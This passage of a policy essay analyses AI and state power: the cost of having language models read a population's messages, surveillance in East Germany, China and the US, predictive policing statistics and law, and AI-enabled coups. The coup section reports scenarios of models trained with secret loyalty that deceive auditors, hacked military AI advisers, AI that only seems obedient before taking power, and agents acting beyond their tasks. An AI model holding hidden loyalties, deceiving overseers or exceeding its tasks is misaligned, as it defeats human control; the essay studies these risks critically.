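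Agencies also have more reason to collect data when AI makes it easier to draw inferences from it. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI and surveillance capitalism are undermining democracy*, the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian calls this a ratchet. An agency needs more data about a person and about many others to infer more about that person, and once it has the data, somebody will want to draw further inferences from it. His example is menstrual-tracking data, which investigators have used to pursue people who sought abortions.

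Amodei says that current civil liberties law does not account for AI that can infer private details from widely available information. Restricting what police may collect does little if they can use AI to infer the private details from information they are allowed to have.

Once AI has analyzed the surveillance data, the bottleneck is checking the flags and acting on them. If a system flagged one person in every thousand each day in a country of 10 million, it would produce 10,000 flags a day. At half an hour each, checking them would take 5,000 hours, or 625 people working eight-hour days. A force with as many staff per inhabitant as the Stasi would have about 55,000. This comparison overstates the savings, since the 625 would only read summaries, while the Stasi also guarded buildings and followed suspects. But it suggests that a government would need few people to learn what its population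 is doing.

### The cost of reading everything

Suppose a government has a language model read 27,000 tokens a day for each of 10 million people, or 270 billion tokens a day in total. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, this would cost $270,000 a day, or about $99 million a year, which is less than $10 per person.

A token is about three quarters of an English word, so 27,000 tokens is roughly 20,000 words. Matthias Mehl and colleagues fitted 396 university students with recorders for a study published in 2007 and found that they spoke about 16,000 words a day. The allowance would cover everything a typical student said aloud in a day, plus 4,000 words of messages. Most people probably produce much less in a form that a government could obtain.

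People could not do this reading at any realistic cost. At 250 words a minute, reading one person's 20,000 words takes 80 minutes, so covering the whole population would take about 1.7 million people working eight-hour shifts every day of the year. Even at $20,000 a year each, their wages would total about $33 billion, more than 300 times the price of the model.

The result depends directly on the price and the population, as the table shows for the same 27,000 tokens.

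| People watched | $0.10 per million tokens | $1 per million tokens | $10 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $10 million a year | $99 million | $990 million |
| 340 million (roughly the United States) | $340 million | $3.4 billion | $34 billion |
| 1.4 billion (roughly China) | $1.4 billion | $14 billion | $138 billion |

A government could use a cheap model to read everything and a stronger one to reread only the most interesting 1 per cent. If the stronger model cost $10 per million tokens, the second reading would add about $10 million a year to the $99 million.

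The calculation assumes that the government already has the text, but end-to-end encrypted messages are readable only on the sender's and recipient's devices, so officials would have to break into phones or force companies to change their software. It leaves out the costs of recording, transcribing and storing speech. It also assumes that the model has no memory of earlier days. If the model reread each person's previous 30 days every morning, the yearly cost would rise from $99 million to about $3.1 billion. Keeping a running summary of 3,000 tokens per person would add only about 11 per cent to the $99 million, but the summary might omit something that mattered later. The calculation also excludes wages for officers, judges and jailers, and compensation for people whom the system wrongly accused.

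Accounting for these omissions could easily multiply the cost several times, but the total would still be small beside a national police budget. Bostrom's neck tags, at about $140 per person per year, would cost 14 times as much as this reading. The reading also does not require a frontier model, so a capability cap set at the level of today's systems would not prevent it. A state could run a suitable open-weight model without any company's permission.

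Surveillance has also done social and economic harm. Lichter and colleagues compared counties on either side of internal East German borders, where regional Stasi offices had chosen different densities of informers but Berlin set the same economic policy for everyone. After reunification, people in the more heavily watched counties trusted strangers less, had fewer close friends and volunteered less often. Unemployment was also higher, by an estimated difference of about 0.84 percentage points between a county at the 75th percentile of informer density and one at the 25th. A revised version of the study, published in 2021, again found persistently lower trust.

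They think the harm does not depend on the technology. That may be right about fear, since people who believe a machine reads their messages will write less freely. But part of the damage in East Germany surely came from discovering that a friend had been an informer, and surveillance by a language model does not require informers. If so, a government could watch people more closely while doing less harm to the economy that funds the surveillance, which would remove one of its reasons to hold back.

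### Evidence from China

The best statistical evidence concerns facial recognition, an older kind of AI. *AI-tocracy* (Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, 2023) combined nearly three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with a database that identifies protests and other unrest from news reports. It found that local governments bought more facial recognition technology and more high-resolution cameras after unrest in their areas.

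Beraja and colleagues then tested whether the purchases reduced unrest. They used the weather, which affects how likely people are to gather in the street. Comparing places with and without cameras would mislead, because officials buy cameras where they expect trouble. Weather that would normally have brought people out led to less unrest in areas that had bought more of the technology. The companies also produced about 49 per cent more software in the two years after a government contract than before it.

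This is good evidence that local officials believed in the technology and fairly good evidence that it helped them. The size of the effect is harder to judge, because censorship keeps some protests out of the news and officials who buy cameras may tighten control in other ways at the same time.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same four economists, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import this technology from China, especially in years of unrest at home. It found no such pattern in imports of American AI. The political scientist Xu Xu (2021) studied an earlier wave of Chinese digital surveillance by comparing counties before and after they installed it. Afterward, local governments spent more on security, arrested more political activists, and spent less on public services. Xu's explanation is that rulers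 have to keep everyone reasonably content when they cannot tell who is hostile, but once they can identify opponents, they may arrest them and save the money.

Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region in north-west China, is the most extreme case. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch worked with a security firm to reverse-engineer the phone app that police there used with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Officers entered details about each person, and the platform alerted them to people to investigate. Grounds for suspicion included using too much electricity, avoiding the front door and rarely talking to the neighbours.

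Much of the app's logic was simple. For example, if the person driving a car was not its registered owner, the app would send an officer to find out why. In November 2019, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published leaked documents showing what happened to people the platform flagged. In one week of June 2017, it listed 24,412 suspicious people in southern Xinjiang. Officials sent 15,683 of them, nearly two thirds, to internment camps, which they called education and training, and jailed another 706.

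Crude inference did not prevent coercion on a huge scale, because officials did not need to be right. The platform helped the authorities choose whom to detain, but staff still carried out the detentions. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold found that Xinjiang advertised more than 90,000 security jobs in the year from August 2016.

### Monitoring in the United States

American agencies have used AI most openly on foreigners, who have the weakest legal protection. Axios reported on 6 March 2025 that the State Department had started "Catch and Revoke", a programme that would use AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for signs of sympathy with terrorism after the Hamas attack on Israel. Brookings' *How AI can enable public surveillance* (2025) adds that the Department of Homeland Security confirmed it was using digital tools to search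 posts by visa and green card applicants for "extremist" rhetoric or "antisemitic activity". It was unclear how officials would define those terms, or whether they might include criticism of a foreign government.

Peter Hatch, an immigration investigator, testified in a Boston court in July 2025 that analysts had gone through more than 5,000 names, most of them from Canary Mission, a private website that lists pro-Palestinian activists. The analysts wrote reports on between 100 and 200 people. A private group had done much of the collecting and flagging, and government staff did the reading, so AI may have contributed little to the best-known cases. The numbers also suggest how many more people a state could investigate if AI did the reading.

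In September 2025 the judge in that case, William Young, ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting non-citizens for deportation because of pro-Palestinian speech. In January 2026 he limited the relief to members of the academic associations that had sued. The case concerned punishment for speech, and the government could still use software to read what visa holders write. Screening has also expanded. In June 2025 the State Department began telling applicants for student visas to make their social media profiles public, and that December it extended the instruction to skilled workers on H-1B visas.

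The evidence about citizens is weaker. Brookings cites a Reuters report that appointees had told managers at the Environmental Protection Agency that AI would look for hostility to Donald Trump or Elon Musk in workers' communications. The agency called this "categorically false". Venkatasubramanian reports that immigration officers have used medical and financial information that people gave other parts of government on a promise of privacy. They could do this by joining existing records, without an advanced model.

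### When rulers need fewer people

Even after identifying their opponents, rulers need soldiers, police officers and officials to remove them. Dean Ball worries that rulers may soon be able to replace these people with machines, and taxpayers with data centres. He traces rulers' dependence on people to a long process of bargaining, in which rulers had to give something in return for service and taxes. He borrows James Madison's phrase "parchment barriers" for constitutional limits with no independent power behind them.

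The protection people get from a ruler's dependence on their cooperation is easy to overstate. The Stasi found enough informers, and Bruce shows that many joined under pressure. Officers blackmailed some with their Nazi past and hinted to others that they might lose their jobs. People who refused suffered no harm, but they did not know that in advance. Someone deciding alone usually complies. Dependence limits a ruler mainly when many people refuse together, as the forces in Leipzig did, or when they carry out orders slowly and badly.

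In South Korea, for example, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024, and troops entered the National Assembly. Lawmakers still got inside and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, which was lifted within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it credited this partly to citizens who had resisted and to soldiers and police who had been passive in carrying out their orders. Machines designed to follow the president's commands might have cleared the building before the vote.

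Ball's point about revenue is less certain. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares the problem to the resource curse, the tendency of governments that live on oil money to be less accountable to taxpayers. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. A country might likewise tax its data centres and stay democratic if its institutions were strong before the money arrived.

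### Forethought's routes to a coup

An April 2025 report from Forethought examines how one person or a small group could use AI to seize a state, including an established democracy. It assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy, which was far beyond what systems could do at the time. Given such AI, three conditions would make a coup easier.

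AI systems could be openly loyal to a leader. A president could demand that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, and engineers might never settle what the robots should do when his order is illegal. AI systems could also be secretly loyal. The head of an AI company could train a model to serve him while it appeared to serve its users, then have it build successors with the same hidden loyalty, until one of them controlled weapons. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the strongest systems, on security grounds, and use them to plan or hack while everyone else used weaker ones.

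Forethought describes five ways to turn these conditions into power. It gives no figures for the lead each would need, so the third column below is an inference from how each would work.

| Route | What the plotters must have | Lead over others | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed forces loyal to one leader | Authority over what the army buys | None | Officers, legislators and journalists |
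| Armed forces with a secret loyalty | Control over how an AI company trains its models | Enough to deceive the auditors | Auditors who can inspect the model and its training data |
| Hacking automated forces | Exclusive access to the best hacking systems | Large, across many military networks at once | Defenders with comparable AI |
| Building a private army in secret | AI that designs weapons, and robots to make them | Very large, and for long enough to build | Suppliers, neighbours and satellites |
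| A conventional coup, or the slow removal of checks | Better strategy, propaganda and surveillance | Modest | Courts, voters and rival parties |

None of these requires a fully automated army. Forethought points out that more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions, because the rest of the army stayed out. A few thousand autonomous drones around a capital might be enough if human soldiers elsewhere hesitated. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the army has not fully automated its forces but relies increasingly on AI for strategic advice. Several companies supply AI systems, but most personnel use the same one because it is the most capable. The plotters hack that system to tell personnel that the coup has already succeeded.

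### How large a lead, and how secret

Open loyalty is the easiest route to understand and the one for which a technological lead matters least, because a government could buy obedient drones on the open market. A cap on capability could prevent this only if it was low enough to rule out competent autonomous weapons and also applied to armies.

The other routes depend on a capability gap, and today's gaps look too small. A company that keeps a model to itself for three months is about 4 points ahead on Epoch AI's index, which is enough to help a hacker but not to defeat an army. If AI research progressed ten times faster, the same three months would give it a lead of nearly 38 points, more than the difference between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The danger from exclusive access depends heavily on whether recursive self-improvement happens and how fast it goes. Someone who doubts it will happen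 has good reason to worry much more about loyal systems than about exclusive access.

A lead in software also has to be turned into physical power. Forethought imagines a company that automates its factories, invents years of technology in months and builds tiny drones to neutralise key officials. The company would need robots that can replace factory workers, as well as metals, chips and electricity from outside suppliers, some of whom would ask what the supplies were for. Plotters would be more likely to succeed by hacking or misdirecting weapons that a government had already bought.

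Software projects are easier to keep secret. Forethought notes that developers did not have to disclose what their internal models could do, and expects companies to need fewer human researchers as AI takes over the work. Fewer researchers would make leaks less likely, since leaks usually come from people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed well over 100,000 people, and Soviet spies learned its purpose even though most of the workers did not. A project run by five people and a million copies of a model would have far fewer people who could become spies or whistleblowers.

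It would also give the five people little protection against their own machines. Ball observes that the agents in the Hugging Face incident acted beyond their tasks and built on one another's discoveries in ways their operators had not anticipated. Forethought accepts that someone might stage a coup using AI that only seemed obedient, then lose power to it. A careful plotter would want to rule this out first and might be unable to, though ambitious people sometimes act before they are sure.

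### Who would refuse

Generals and senior officials have their own reasons to oppose a leader who wants obedient machines. Many believe in the constitution they swore to defend. Those who don't could still notice that a ruler with loyal machines no longer needs allies, so an officer who helps automate the army gives up his own leverage. Forethought makes this point about plotters' supporters, whom a new ruler could replace with AI once he was secure.

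Machines can replace an army without anyone proposing it. A defence ministry buys drones to match a rival's, then software to coordinate them, then a system that reacts faster than an officer could. Each purchase has a good military justification, and Forethought expects that in a crisis few people would dwell on the risk of a coup. Officials can refuse most effectively while the state still needs them, which is before the danger is obvious. Rules written into the machines might later serve the same purpose as their refusal, but someone would have to insist on them when the machines are bought.

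Militaries are cautious about weapons they can't predict, and this will delay adoption, as will the general slowness that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. But if a rival adopts a weapon that works, an army, unlike a bank or a hospital, may not feel it can wait a decade to see how the weapon turns out.

### Why autocracies may gain more

AI's larger and more probable effect on tyranny may be to preserve dictatorships that would otherwise have fallen, although most discussion concerns the risk to democracies. Lichter and colleagues cite a 2014 estimate that more than a third of the world's population lived in authoritarian states.

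Dictators have more to fear from the people around them than from the public. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik (2012) found that of 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, insiders removed 205 in coups. A dictator needs an army strong enough to crush a revolt, but an army that strong can also remove him. Automated forces that obeyed only him would solve this problem, and using AI to read his officers' messages cheaply would help even before such forces existed. He could also adopt both faster than a democratic leader, because he would have no court to delay him and no opposition to question their use.

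A democratic leader starts with less control than a dictator and faces more obstacles. Visa screening in the United States has shown that officials will use AI surveillance tools on people with weak rights, and that judges can still restrain them to some extent. Losing a democracy is probably less likely than strengthening an existing dictatorship, but it would be worse, particularly if the democracy led the world in AI, so Forethought is right to concentrate on it.

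AI would not make a dictator's information reliable. East Germany's leaders misjudged the country even though Stasi officers met their targets for meetings and reports. People who know a machine is reading their messages will praise the government, and local officials may adjust the system to report what their superiors want to hear. Automated forces would also make the dictator dependent on whoever builds and maintains them. A dictator who bought them from Chinese companies, as many autocracies already buy facial recognition, would need fewer loyal soldiers but would have to trust the Chinese government not to switch the machines off.

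## Predicting crimes before they happen

Some governments want to predict who will commit crimes, as well as monitor what people are doing now. The film *Minority Report* (2002), in which police arrest people for murders they have not yet committed, popularized the term "pre-crime". GIS Reports' *The many dangers of AI in state hands* argues that the idea is no longer far-fetched, and warns that tools which now forecast where crimes will happen could soon flag particular people who have done nothing wrong.

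Predictive policing is police use of forecasts about places or people. A forecast might be that burglaries are likely on one street tonight, or that one man has a 5 per cent chance of committing serious violence within nine years. Pre-crime begins when the state coerces someone because of a forecast, for instance by detaining him.

Coercion of this kind is older than AI. Between 2005 and 2012, courts in England and Wales sentenced about 8,700 people to imprisonment for public protection. These prisoners served a minimum term for what they had done, then stayed in prison until a parole board judged them safe to release. Parliament abolished the sentence in 2012, but not for people already serving it, and more than 2,000 of them were still in prison in 2025.

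### From records to a decision

In *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service*, Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues (2025) describe how analysts build a forecast about people. They did the research for the UK Ministry of Justice, using the records of 274,811 people in England and Wales who had at least one conviction before 2015.

The analysts collected more than 1,500 variables from prison, probation and police databases, such as past offences, behaviour in prison and probation officers' assessments. They then checked which people were convicted of serious violence between January 2015 and January 2024, and found that 4.2 per cent were. A computer program searches for patterns that connect the earlier records with the later convictions, and uses them to give each person a score, usually a probability.

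Somebody must then choose a threshold. The prison and probation service sorts people into low, medium and high risk. A lower threshold catches more future offenders but also flags more people who would not offend, so choosing one means deciding whether it is worse to miss an offender or to flag someone wrongly.

Lastly, officials act on the result. Probation staff in England and Wales already use scores from older tools when they write reports for courts and plan supervision, though never as the only basis for a decision. From 2016 to 2021, police in Durham used a program that sorted suspects by their risk of offending over the next two years. Those at moderate risk could join a rehabilitation scheme and avoid prosecution, but those at high risk could not.

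These systems learn from convictions or arrests, which are an imperfect record of crime. If nobody catches a violent man, the program treats him as harmless.

### Why an accurate test flags mostly harmless people

Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 adults will commit a homicide in the next year, and that a test is right 99 per cent of the time, both for future killers and for everyone else. It flags 99 of the 100 future killers and 1 per cent of the other 999,900 people, which is 9,999. Only about 1 per cent of the people it flags are future killers.

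The table shows what happens if the test still catches 99 killers but makes fewer mistakes about harmless people.

| Harmless people correctly cleared | Harmless people flagged | Future killers flagged | Share of flagged people who will kill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9,999 | 99 | 1% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 99 | 9% |
| 99.99% | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 99.999% | 10 | 99 | 91% |

Even if a test flagged only one harmless person in 10,000, anyone it flagged would still have at least a 50% chance of being harmless.

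Real homicide is rarer than in this example, so the test would do worse in practice. England and Wales have about 600 homicides a year and roughly 48 million adults. If a different person committed each homicide, there would be about 12 killers per million adults, and about one in 800 people flagged by the 99 per cent test would be a killer.

Forecasters can improve these odds by studying a group in which the crime is more common. In the Ministry of Justice's group, 4.2 per cent went on to serious violence over nine years. If a test were 99 per cent accurate, about 81 per cent of the people it flagged in that group would be future offenders. But no known test is nearly so accurate. If it were right 75 per cent of the time, both for future offenders and for everyone else, about 12 per cent of those flagged would be future offenders. Setchi and colleagues write that nobody can predict such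 an offence "with any high certainty".

### Chicago's list of people

In 2013 the Chicago police gave their commanders a Strategic Subjects List of 426 people they considered at high risk of involvement in gun violence. A very simple model estimated each person's risk of being killed, rather than of killing someone, by counting how often they had been arrested alongside a person who later became a homicide victim, or alongside an associate of such a person.

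Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated this first version for RAND, an American research organisation. Chicago would not assign people to the list at random, so the researchers compared listed people with similar people who were not on it, adjusting for age, arrest history, risk score and other differences. They also examined the city's monthly homicides.

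The list did not reduce killings. Homicides were already falling before it appeared, and listed people were as likely to be killed or shot as those in the comparison group. Of the 405 people killed in the following year, three were on the list. Only about 0.7 per cent of listed people were killed that year, though this was more than 200 times the rate among residents with no criminal record.

The one clear difference was that listed people were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. This rests on nine arrests among listed people and five in the matched group. The police told the researchers that after a shooting they looked for suspects on the list of likely victims. Saunders and colleagues think this may have helped solve crimes. However, detectives who start with a list will find more culprits on it, whether or not the people listed shoot more often.

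The evaluation is weaker evidence of what a serious programme could achieve, because commanders received almost no guidance on what to do with the names. More than two thirds of the management presentations that the researchers observed did not mention the list, and most districts just told officers to contact the people on it. The developers later claimed that 29 per cent of the top 400 people in an improved version were involved in gun violence within 18 months, which would still leave 71 per cent who were not. Chicago stopped using the list in 2019.

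### Forecasts about places

Forecasts of where crime will happen don't single out individuals, and crime does cluster on certain streets. The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, tested forecasts that Geolitica, formerly PredPol, made for Plainfield, New Jersey, between February and December 2018 in *How we assessed the accuracy of predictive policing software* (2023). Such forecasts are hard to check because if a patrol visits a place and no crime occurs, the forecast may have been wrong or the patrol may have prevented the crime. Plainfield's police had rarely acted on the forecasts, so the reporters could leave out the few places officers had visited and still have 23,631 forecasts to check.

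Of 5,722 forecasts of robbery or aggravated assault, 0.6 per cent matched a reported crime in type, time and place. For burglary, the figure was 0.1 per cent. Across all the types of crime it forecast, the software anticipated 34 of 336 reported crimes.

The Markup's conclusion that the software was only slightly better than throwing darts at a map seems too harsh on the robbery and assault forecasts. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or roughly 465 of the boxes the reporters used. If each forecast covered a 12-hour shift, a box chosen at random had about one chance in 2,000 of containing one of these crimes. The software was right about once in 180 times. It may have been ten times better than chance and still nearly useless, because the crimes were so rare at any one place and time.

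The software's predictions need to be compared with those of police officers who know the town. The Markup quotes the police chief of Elgin, Illinois, who wrote that many of her officers thought they could make similar predictions from experience. Field trials of software that predicts where crime will happen have had mixed results. Saunders and colleagues mention one in which patrols guided by the software reduced crime more than patrols guided by human analysts, though the software's developers helped write the study. Another trial found no reduction in property crime.

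### When police find crime where they look

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police have recorded 11 crimes in the north and 10 in the south. A program sends the only patrol to the north. The patrol finds one crime a day there and none in the south, where nobody is looking. After 100 days the records show 111 crimes in the north and 10 in the south, and the program appears to have been right.

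Danielle Ensign, Sorelle Friedler, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and colleagues analysed this feedback loop mathematically in 2018. They found that a small difference between two districts could eventually draw nearly all patrols to one of them. As a correction, they proposed giving less weight to crimes found where the police were already likely to be. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published method on drug records from Oakland, California. The method would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although surveys suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

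Both studies were simulations. The loop should be weaker for burglary, which victims usually report, than for drug offences, which police mostly discover. A randomised trial in Los Angeles found no significant difference in the ethnic mix of arrests between patrols guided by software and those guided by analysts. But the analysts also worked from police records, so the trial could not reveal a bias shared by the software and the analysts.

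Chicago shows how a feedback loop could start for individuals. Officers were about 50 per cent more likely to record a contact with people on its list. The first version of the model did not use those contacts, so they did not feed back into people's scores. But a later system that treated frequent police contact as a sign of danger would raise people's scores because the police had already been watching them.

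Chicago's model and Geolitica's 2018 forecasts are old, and neither resembles a modern language model. The Ministry of Justice research is more recent and used much more data, but adding records from two police forces did not significantly improve its forecasts. Those records covered fewer than 9 per cent of the people and were too sparse to show whether police data would help.

### Current British projects

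That research caused alarm before it was published. In April 2025 the civil liberties group Statewatch published *UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system*, which described what the government then called the Homicide Prediction Project. Desmarais (2025) reported the story for Euronews. Statewatch found references to "future operationalisation" in official documents, and said that Greater Manchester Police had shared data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people, including victims and witnesses.

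The Ministry of Justice had given a different account in its reply to an information request, *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2023). It said the work was only research, no individual's treatment would depend on it, and the police data covered only people in the study, all of whom had convictions. Perhaps the police handed over a large file and the analysts kept only the matching records, but the published documents do not settle this.

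The finished report, published in December 2025, describes research rather than a working tool, as the ministry had promised. But it also recommends improvements to the scores that probation staff already use and encourages police forces to develop their own predictors, with safeguards against bias. Statewatch was therefore right that the work could affect people later. The report also cites earlier government research which found that existing scores were less accurate for Black, Asian and mixed-ethnicity offenders than for white ones.

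West Midlands Police has come closer to a tool for daily use. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner (2023) published an evaluation of a dashboard that shows officers how much harm a known offender has caused and how likely the offender is to progress to more serious crime. Setchi and colleagues report that neither measure was in operational use by late 2025. *Rethinking how we assess the risk of violent reoffending* (Dickson, 2025) describes a separate study of whether OxRec, a risk tool from Sweden, could help courts and prisons in England and Wales.

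In August 2025 the British government announced £4 million for early prototypes of an interactive crime map, which it wants to complete by 2030. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2026) notes reports that the map might use social media to spot antisocial behaviour. The government also planned to use data on the behaviour of known offenders to predict where crime will happen, so a street might be marked as high-risk because of one resident's record.

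TPI's *Il Governo britannico userà l'AI per identificare i bambini* reports on a February 2026 Ministry of Justice plan to use AI to alert schools, health workers and others when a child is likely to become involved in crime, so that they can offer support. The data would come from the health service, social services, police, schools and the benefits system. The plan was at an early stage in March, when a minister said in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Crime Prevention* (2026) that the advisory panel did not yet exist and had made no recommendations about data.

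### The case for early warning

Supporters of the children's plan argue that changing a life is easier before a crisis than after it. Key4biz's *UK, l'AI per prevedere e prevenire la criminalità minorile* cites official figures showing that 33 per cent of children who have been in care receive a caution before they turn 18, compared with 4 per cent of other children. A service with a limited budget for mentors should take this difference into account.

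A flag that is wrong most of the time can still be useful if the flagged person would welcome the response. The economist Sara Heller and colleagues later built a richer model from Chicago police records. Almost 13 per cent of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk became shooting victims within 18 months. That would be a terrible basis for locking them up, but a good reason to offer them protection, treatment or a job.

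The evidence that such offers work is promising but incomplete. In the READI Chicago trial, researchers randomly offered 18 months of paid work and behavioural therapy to some of 2,456 men at high risk. The offer produced no significant fall in the trial's main measure of serious violence. Arrests for shootings and killings fell by an estimated 65 per cent among those who took part, though this could have been chance. The improvement was concentrated among men recommended by outreach workers rather than those selected by an algorithm.

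Flagging children in order to help them can also harm them. Two thirds of children who have been in care receive no caution, but a flag might lead their teachers to expect trouble. Parents may stop talking frankly to a doctor if they think the notes will feed a crime forecast. Some of the difference between the two groups of children may also arise because staff in children's homes sometimes call the police about behaviour that parents would handle themselves. Keeping the flags away from the police would reduce these risks, and would prevent a repeat of what happened in Chicago, where officers used a list of potential victims to look for suspects.

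### What much stronger AI could change

Poor forecasts can have several causes, and more intelligence addresses only some of them. A weak program may miss patterns in its records, the records may lack relevant facts, or the outcome may depend on events that have not yet happened.

Better AI would find patterns that older programs missed, but there may be few left to find. In a competition that Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams used thousands of facts about more than 4,000 families to predict outcomes such as a child's school grades. The best entries predicted these outcomes only slightly better than a simple model with four variables.

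Chance is harder to overcome. Setchi and colleagues note that some attacks fail to kill only because doctors arrive quickly or a wound misses a vital organ by millimetres. If a forecaster knew everything about 1,000 men today and correctly gave each a 5 per cent chance of killing someone, about 50 would kill. If what separates them from the other 950 is quarrels that have not started, no amount of intelligence could identify the 50 today.

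Stronger AI would help most with planned crimes and with short-notice warnings. A man who intends to attack a school may write about it, research previous attacks and buy a weapon. The Government Office for Science's *Current evidence around the cause of violence-fixated individuals* (2026), a summary of an expert meeting, explains why general risk factors are poor at identifying such people. The factors combine differently in each case, and many, such as mental illness and family breakdown, are common among people who never hurt anyone. An AI that read the man's messages could find the plan itself without relying on those factors.

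Finding someone's plan for a crime is closer to ordinary detective work than to predicting a crime from their background. Many legal systems already punish conspiracy and some acts of preparation. To find plans among people nobody suspects, the state would have to monitor nearly everyone, which AI has made much cheaper. Stronger AI may therefore mainly make the surveillance behind forecasts more useful, while forecasts of who will kill next year remain poor. A capability cap would have little effect on existing forecasting systems, which mostly need only simple statistics.

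### How poor forecasts can still control people

A ruler who cares only about reducing killings could detain all 10,098 people whom the 99 per cent test flags. About 1 per cent of adults would be in detention, not far above the roughly 0.7 per cent in American prisons and jails. Homicides would fall by up to 99 per cent, and the government could claim that the system worked. Nobody could show which 9,999 detainees were harmless, because none of them would have had the chance to live peacefully for a year.

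The same test would also be a strong deterrent if its results depended on what people did, even though nearly everyone in detention would be innocent. Planning a killing would raise a person's chance of detention from 1 per cent to 99 per cent. A judge can use the share of flagged people who are guilty to decide how far to trust a flag, but the deterrent depends on how much people reduce their risk of detention by obeying the law.

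Deterrence fails if people cannot change their scores. Chicago's first model counted a person's past arrests alongside people who later became victims, so a man who gave up crime would have kept much of his score. A ruler who wanted obedience would do better to watch current behaviour and keep the exact rules secret, so that people avoided anything that might count against them. Even then, people would gain little by obeying if the system punished them almost at random.

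Prediction works better for political control than for preventing murder, because dissent is much more common. If 5 per cent of the 1,000,000 adults opposed the government, a test that was right 99 per cent of the time would flag 49,500 opponents and 9,500 others, so about 84 per cent of those flagged would be opponents. The government could also tolerate a much worse test, as Xinjiang's officials did when they interned people on crude grounds. The failures in Chicago and Plainfield are therefore little reassurance against a government that is willing to punish the wrong people.

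### What the law forbids

The European Convention on Human Rights presumes anyone charged with a crime to be innocent until proved guilty. Read literally, this does not protect someone who is on a risk list but has not been charged. The Convention's right to liberty gives such people some protection. It allows detention to prevent an offence, but in *Guzzardi v. Italy* (1980) the European Court of Human Rights held that the authorities must have a concrete and specific offence in mind, and may not detain people as a general policy because they seem inclined to crime. In a 2018 case from Denmark, the court accepted that police could hold football fans for several hours to prevent an imminent fight.

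The presumption would matter even if forecasts were nearly perfect, because a person who has not yet acted can still change his mind. Defenders of preventive detention can reply that states quarantine people with dangerous infections who have done nothing wrong. But quarantine normally ends when the infection does, while a man who is dangerous because of his personality or history may be unable to show that the danger has passed, as the British prisoners held for public protection found.

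The EU's AI Act goes further than the Convention by restricting the forecast itself. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) has banned AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means automatically evaluating someone using personal data, such as nationality, debts or type of car. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. It also generally does not cover forecasts about places.

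The ban's scope depends largely on the word "solely". A tool that also uses data on past criminal behaviour is likely to be classed as high-risk, which the Act permits subject to duties such as testing and human oversight. The Ministry of Justice's model would probably fall into this category if an EU country used it. Chicago's first model might also escape the ban, because it predicted who would become a victim rather than who would commit a crime, although the police later used it to look for suspects.

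The ban also applies whether the purpose is to punish or to help. An EU version of the British plan for children might be illegal if it relied only on health, school and family records, even if it led only to the offer of a mentor. However, the ban does not prevent a government from detaining people on an official's hunch, and it does not apply to systems that states use exclusively for national security.

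Britain is outside the EU, so the Act does not bind its police or ministries when they act at home. The Convention does bind them, and British courts can use its right to privacy to stop some data collection. But the Convention does not specifically ban predicting who will commit a crime.

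## Why governments are said to need an edge over hostile states

Governments usually defend exemptions like the one in the EU's AI Act by pointing to hostile states. They argue that if a rival has stronger AI, a country that restricts its own security services will be unable to protect itself. People who say a government needs "an edge" rarely say what it needs an edge in. A state can want AI for at least five purposes, and a lead over rivals matters much more for some than for others.

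### What a lead is good for

In June Amodei imagined a data centre containing 100 million geniuses, with 10 million working on each of military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, intelligence and general science. The example shows how broad the advantage could be, but not which kinds of work a state must do better than its rivals.

A lead in AI matters most for finding and fixing flaws in a country's own software. An attacker with an equally good model can search for the same flaws at the same time. The defender has to fix every flaw that matters, because the attacker needs only one.

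The case for an edge is more mixed in intelligence work. An agency needs a good model to read what it has already collected or to get early warning of an attack, but it doesn't need a better model than a rival state has. Breaking into the rival's networks is harder without a lead, because the rival can use its own AI to find and repair weaknesses in them.

A lead in AI turns into better weapons only slowly. Suppose a missile takes one year to design and two years to test and build. If better AI halves the design time, the missile is ready after 30 months instead of 36, and a rival that gets the same AI half a year later will not be helpless. Developers can update drone software much faster, so a lead might matter within weeks for drones. For most other weapons, a state that only wants to stop an invasion can probably manage with parity.

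Economic strength depends more on how widely businesses use AI than on who has the best model. If AI added one percentage point to a country's annual growth, its economy would be about 22 per cent larger after 20 years than it would otherwise have been. A country could get much of that growth from models a year behind the frontier.

A state can deter an attack without being ahead of its rival, as long as it can do unacceptable damage in return. In 2025 China had about 600 nuclear warheads and the United States had about 3,700 in its military stockpile, yet the United States could not safely attack China. AI could change this if it helped one side find the other's missile submarines or disable its launch systems. A state that relies on deterrence therefore must not fall so far behind in AI that it loses the ability to retaliate.

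### Attack and defence in computer networks

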